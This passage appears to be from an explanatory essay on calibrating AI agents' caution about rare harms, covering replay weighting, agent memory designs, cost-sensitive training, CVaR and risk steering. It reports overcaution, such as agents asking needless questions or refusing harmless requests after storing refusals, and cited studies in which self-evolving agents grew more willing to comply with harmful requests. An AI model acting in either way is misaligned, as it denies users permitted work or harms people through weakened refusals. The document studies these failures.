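On its own, this would teach the program that surprising events are common. Schaul and colleagues therefore made the program learn less from each replay of an experience that it replayed often, using the weight

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

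where N is the number of stored experiences and β sets how much of the bias the weight removes. They started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1, the full correction, by the end of training, because they expected a small bias to matter little early on. The program beat a version with random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

The same arithmetic works for an agent whose memory is lopsided. Suppose an agent has stored 500 harmful deletions and 500 harmless ones, although only 1 real deletion in 1,000 is harmful. If it simply counts its memories, it will put the risk at 50%. To correct this, divide each kind's real share by its stored share. A harmful memory gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a harmless one 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The 500 harmful memories then count as 1 case and the 500 harmless ones as 999, which gives the right answer. Raising the weights to the power β gives a partial correction:

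| β | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 50% |
| 0.4 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.1% |

A precaution that takes 5 minutes and always prevents a loss of 500 minutes breaks even at a risk of 1%. With β at 0.5 or below, the agent would take it every time, even though the true risk is only 0.1%. With the full correction, it would not. The agent still learns from all 500 accidents, so it can recognise danger well, and the correction doesn't change the severity of each harm.

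This correction only works if someone knows the real rate. Schaul's program could work out its own weights because it stored every recent experience and skewed only how often it replayed each one. An agent that keeps its accidents and throws away the uneventful days can't work out those weights. If someone then tells it that 1 deletion in 100 is harmful, its "corrected" estimate will be 1 in 100, even if that figure is wrong.

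### Replay in language models

Prioritised replay did not transfer well to language models at first. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried it on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They set priorities by the size of the reward or penalty, which is closer to severity than to surprise. On all seven main tasks, the best score was lower than with no replay. In a task that required searching for answers, for instance, the best score was 34% with prioritised replay and 51% without replay.

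They blamed the speed at which language models change during training. An old episode with a high priority keeps coming back long after the model has stopped behaving that way. Their remedy was to multiply each priority by

exp(−Δ/τ),

where Δ is the number of training steps since the episode and τ sets how fast it fades. With τ = 500, a priority halves about every 350 steps. This version had the best score on all seven tasks, including 74% on the search task. In one puzzle, adding importance weights raised the best score only from 26.6% to 28.1%, but it stopped performance from declining later in training.

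None of these tasks involved a rare, severe harm, and fading could be dangerous in a task that did. After 3,500 steps, an accident would have less than a thousandth of its original priority, so the agent might forget it because it is rare. An old episode can still be good evidence of how dangerous an action is, even if it is a poor example of how the model now behaves. A separate, permanent tally of harms and cases would avoid the problem, though Ma and colleagues didn't test one.

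In other language-model work, *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) uses prioritized replay to choose which problems a model practises on. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replayed only verified successes, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 77.0% to 82.2%. Replaying only successes is sensible in mathematics, where a failed attempt hurts nobody, but an agent that remembered only its successful deletions would conclude that deleting files is harmless. Xie and colleagues noticed this pattern in their tests of misleading memories, where models could give overly optimistic advice when the memories described only the gains from risky investments.

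### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

Many agents never retrain on their experience and only write notes about it, so the remedy has to change what they store. The best-tested idea is to keep the original record next to the lesson drawn from it.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a memory called WikiTrace, in which each lesson links to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record. They instructed the agent to consult these if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. A rule written after an accident would usually meet the last condition. Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links.

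Lee and colleagues also counted how often memory made the agent do worse. On tasks that it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. A judge model attributed 26 such failures to a wrong or misapplied lesson when the agent had the lessons alone, and 13 when it had the links. But the agent chooses when to check the records. In the simulated worlds, it opened them in 44% of attempts at hard tasks but only 22% at easy ones, so a bad rule could survive for a long time in routine work.

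In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, raw records also led to better results than rewritten notes (77% solved against 43%). GPT-5.4 solved 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, so banning edits recovers much of the loss and takes less space than keeping everything. However, some models in the Memory Trap study also misapplied plain transcripts, so keeping raw records doesn't stop an agent from reading too much into them.

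A lesson can also include explicit limits on when it applies. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) required each lesson to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check. Before saving a lesson, the system tested it on tasks where it should help, similar-looking tasks where it might not apply, and tasks the agent could already do. If a lesson helped but also caused failures, the system could once narrow the conditions for applying it and test it again.

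In one run, the system saved only 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Without the similar-looking cases, the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

This is close to what the file-deleting agent needs, because the system would try "always ask" on backed-up files. But it would reject the rule only if the score counted the time that questions take. If the score recorded only whether a file was lost, "always ask" would get a perfect score. The test is also small, with 16 similar-looking cases by default. A lesson that passes all 16 could still fail in as many as 17% of such cases (at the usual 95% confidence level), so the test is far too coarse for rare harms.

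Requiring the agent to fill in a scope field is probably better than hoping it will mention the scope. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, users asked an agent to prioritise speed on one job, and only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that job.

### Counting the days when nothing happened

Several recent designs require more than one incident before an agent trusts a lesson. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a memory that creates or revises a rule only when two episodes support the same rule. The instructions in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reserve high confidence for lessons that several independent episodes support. *Compiled Memory* (2026) gives each lesson a confidence score c, which starts at 0.5. A confirmation changes it to 1 − 0.3(1 − c) and a contradiction to 0.7c, so two confirmations are enough to raise it to 0.955.

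These methods can filter out flukes, but they don't estimate how often a harm occurs. Two accidents in 10 deletions and two in 10,000 would both produce a score of 0.955. Counting every uneventful deletion as a contradiction wouldn't help, because ten of them would reduce the score to about 0.03, even if the rule was worth keeping. When the first episode was a catastrophe, adopting a narrow, provisional rule would be safer than waiting for a second.

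*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a memory that is closer to what the break-even test requires. For every graded episode, it stores the task, the model's view of its own work, the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a lesson. It includes successes, so the agent can count how many cases there were for each failure.

With such a record, the note from the earlier file example could read: "Ask before deleting a file that has no backup. Two of 200 such deletions did harm, and none of 9,800 deletions with a backup did. Asking takes half a minute, and a harmful deletion takes 500 minutes to fix. Review after 200 more deletions without a backup, or if the backup system changes." The rule itself is only a few words longer than "always ask before deleting", and anyone who doubts it can redo the calculation from the figures in the note.

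*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) comes closest among these designs to setting a review date. Its rules gain or lose status depending on how well they predict success, and the system deletes a tentative rule that goes unsupported for a set number of rounds. Deletion is the wrong default for rare harms, because a rule against a 1-in-10,000 accident will go a long time without support, especially if it works. A review should instead reconsider the rule and check the count, which the agent can keep accurate by recording how many of the questions it asked turned out to be necessary.

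Deleting notes that haven't proved useful has similar risks. Xiong and colleagues found that deletion raised a health-records agent's accuracy from 39% to 43% when the system could check usefulness against correct answers. When a language model judged usefulness instead, deletion lowered the accuracy of an agent that detects network attacks from 61% to 53%.

An agent may follow a vivid story over a good note. Xie and colleagues report that when memory held both general guidance and a vivid personal account, such as coffee curing someone's migraine, agents sometimes followed the personal account. The researchers didn't compare the account with a dull version of it, so vividness may not be the reason. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will use a number just because it is available.

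### Comparing harms side by side

It would be easy to have an agent rate a new accident together with several others instead of alone. As described earlier, two models' ratings of money losses reflected the amounts much better when they rated several losses together.

But those were small sums, and the ratings hardly affected the models' choices, so better ratings might not lead to better rules. Ratings also depend on what an accident is compared with, since the same accident may look minor in a list of catastrophes and terrible in a list of typing errors. Comparing every accident with the same list of losses, from a minute's work to a year's, would reduce this problem. Severity ratings don't help the agent estimate probability, which it has to get from its record.

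### Charging for needless caution

If an agent's training penalises harm but not precautions, the best it can do is take every precaution. Cost-sensitive training penalises both. In the file example, it would subtract 0.5 for every question and 500 for every harmful deletion. An agent that learned to minimise its total penalty would then ask whenever the risk was above the break-even probability of 0.1%, even if nobody had specified that threshold.

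Common training shortcuts can distort the proportions between penalties. Schaul and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. With that limit, a 500-minute loss would count as 1 while a question still counted as 0.5, so the agent would become reckless, because asking would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 50%. Dividing every penalty by 500 preserves the proportions, but a needless question then counts as 0.001, and the agent may never detect so small a penalty amid the random variation in training.

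Rare harms also don't appear often enough in training. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, a batch of 100 training cases has a 90% chance of containing none. Trainers can add more harmful cases, but then they have to apply the weights described above, or the agent will learn that harm is common.

The closest tests on language models concern refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of the two, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. So training can discourage both harmful answers and needless refusals. But the measure doesn't depend on how severe a harm would be, so it can't show whether the model's caution was proportionate to severity.

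### Training on the worst cases

Some organisations want more protection against large losses than the average loss justifies. One way to train an agent for this is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

In the file example, 0.02% of deletions are harmful, and an agent that minimises the average loss over all deletions wouldn't ask. The worst 1% of deletions includes all the harmful ones, which make up a fiftieth of that group, so the group's average loss is 500/50 = 10 minutes. An agent that minimises that average would ask every time.

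For any single kind of harm with a probability below 1%, looking only at the worst 1% of outcomes multiplies the expected loss by 100. The overweighting ratio is then 100, but it has the advantage of being chosen openly.

The result changes if the agent looks at whole years instead of single deletions. Over a year of 10,000 deletions, never asking loses 1,000 minutes on average and about 3,300 in the worst 1% of years, assuming that accidents are independent. Always asking takes 5,000 minutes every year, so it is worse even when compared with those worst years. Whoever sets the objective has to choose between the two units. A single deletion is the right unit if one loss could ruin the office, and a year is better if the office can absorb a few losses.

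*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, to train language models to produce less toxic text. CVaR's main weakness is a shortage of data. In 1,000 training cases, the worst 1% is only ten cases, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet contributes no data.

### Turning caution up or down

Engineers can also change a model's attitude to risk without retraining it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles. They used these choices to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with a preference for risk. Adding the pattern made the model choose risky gambles more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. These changes also shifted the model's ratings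 of 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping.

The ratings were easiest to change in the model's earlier layers, and the choices in later ones. So it may be possible to adjust a model's danger ratings partly independently of how much danger it accepts.

Steering is an imprecise way to make caution proportionate, however, because it would make the file-deleting agent bolder about files with no backup as well as files with one. It also affected moral judgements. After one version of steering towards risk, the model called stealing a cable TV connection "slightly unethical", but when steered away from risk, it warned of serious consequences. The smallest chance of a loss in the test gambles was 5%, so the effect of steering on choices involving a 1-in-1,000 risk is unknown.

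### What helps people

People still write many of the rules that agents follow, and replacing percentages with counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, is a well-studied way to help them. Suppose 1 deletion in 1,000 is harmful, and a warning appears for every harmful deletion and for 5% of harmless ones. Many people would struggle to say how likely harm is when the warning appears. It is much easier to see with counts, because out of 1,000 deletions, the warning appears for 1 harmful one and about 50 harmless ones, so about 1 warning in 51 is real. If each question takes half a minute and a harmful deletion wastes 500 minutes, asking about all 51 is well worth it, since it takes about 26 minutes and can save 500.

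People solve Bayesian reasoning problems much more often when the information is given as counts instead of probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people reasoned correctly on 46% of problems with counts and 16% with probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) later reviewed many experiments and put the figures at about 24% and 4%.

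Counts can also backfire when the harm is frightening. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When the report gave the risk as a 20% chance of violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% when it gave the risk as 20 out of every 100 similar patients being violent. The second version probably made them picture the 20 violent patients and forget the other 80.

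A display should therefore show the unharmed cases as clearly as the harmed ones. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) found that a picture chart of success rates reduced the influence of other patients' stories on people's choices between heart treatments. Figures in plain text had done little to counter the magazine story about a woman on welfare. Before discussing a rule, a safety team could put a similar chart of harmed and unharmed cases next to every accident report. An agent that can calculate doesn't need the chart, but it could include the counts in its notes for the people who review them.

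### Could this remove caution that agents need?

The most serious objection is that an agent trained to stop overreacting might become careless about harms whose probability nobody knows, which include many of the worst.

Some evidence suggests that agents lose caution easily. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before. In one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. Extra instructions of the same length had almost no effect on either model, so the content of the experience caused the increase. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell by 45% after it built up a memory, and the success rate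 of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Nobody had trained these agents to be calibrated. But calibration training also relies on records in which almost nothing goes wrong, so it could have the same effect.

One reply is that these agents drew the wrong conclusion from their records. A thousand ordinary purchases are no evidence about whether to help someone commit fraud, so the agents again applied a lesson too broadly. More caution overall didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store their refusals as well, the agents became safer but also started refusing harmless requests.

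A calibrated agent also shouldn't treat an unknown risk as zero. If it starts with an estimate of 1% and gives that estimate the weight of 100 cases, it needs more than 900 harmless cases to bring the estimate below 0.1%. With a short record, it will keep asking. Calibration can also make an agent stricter, since some models give rare losses too little weight.

Needless caution also has dangers, because people who get too many questions start to miss the important ones, as Anthropic's testers did.

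These replies don't fully answer the objection. Training on harms that people can count may reduce caution about harms that they can't, and the steering experiment shows that a model's attitudes to very different risks can move together. Developers could check for this by keeping some severe hazards out of training and testing the agent on them after each round. If its caution about those hazards drops, the training has gone too far. For irreversible harms with no useful record, developers could keep a fixed limit, state it openly and train for proportion only within it.

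The objection therefore applies much more strongly to making an agent less cautious in general than to narrowing a particular rule. An agent that stops asking about backed-up files is still as careful with files that have no backup.
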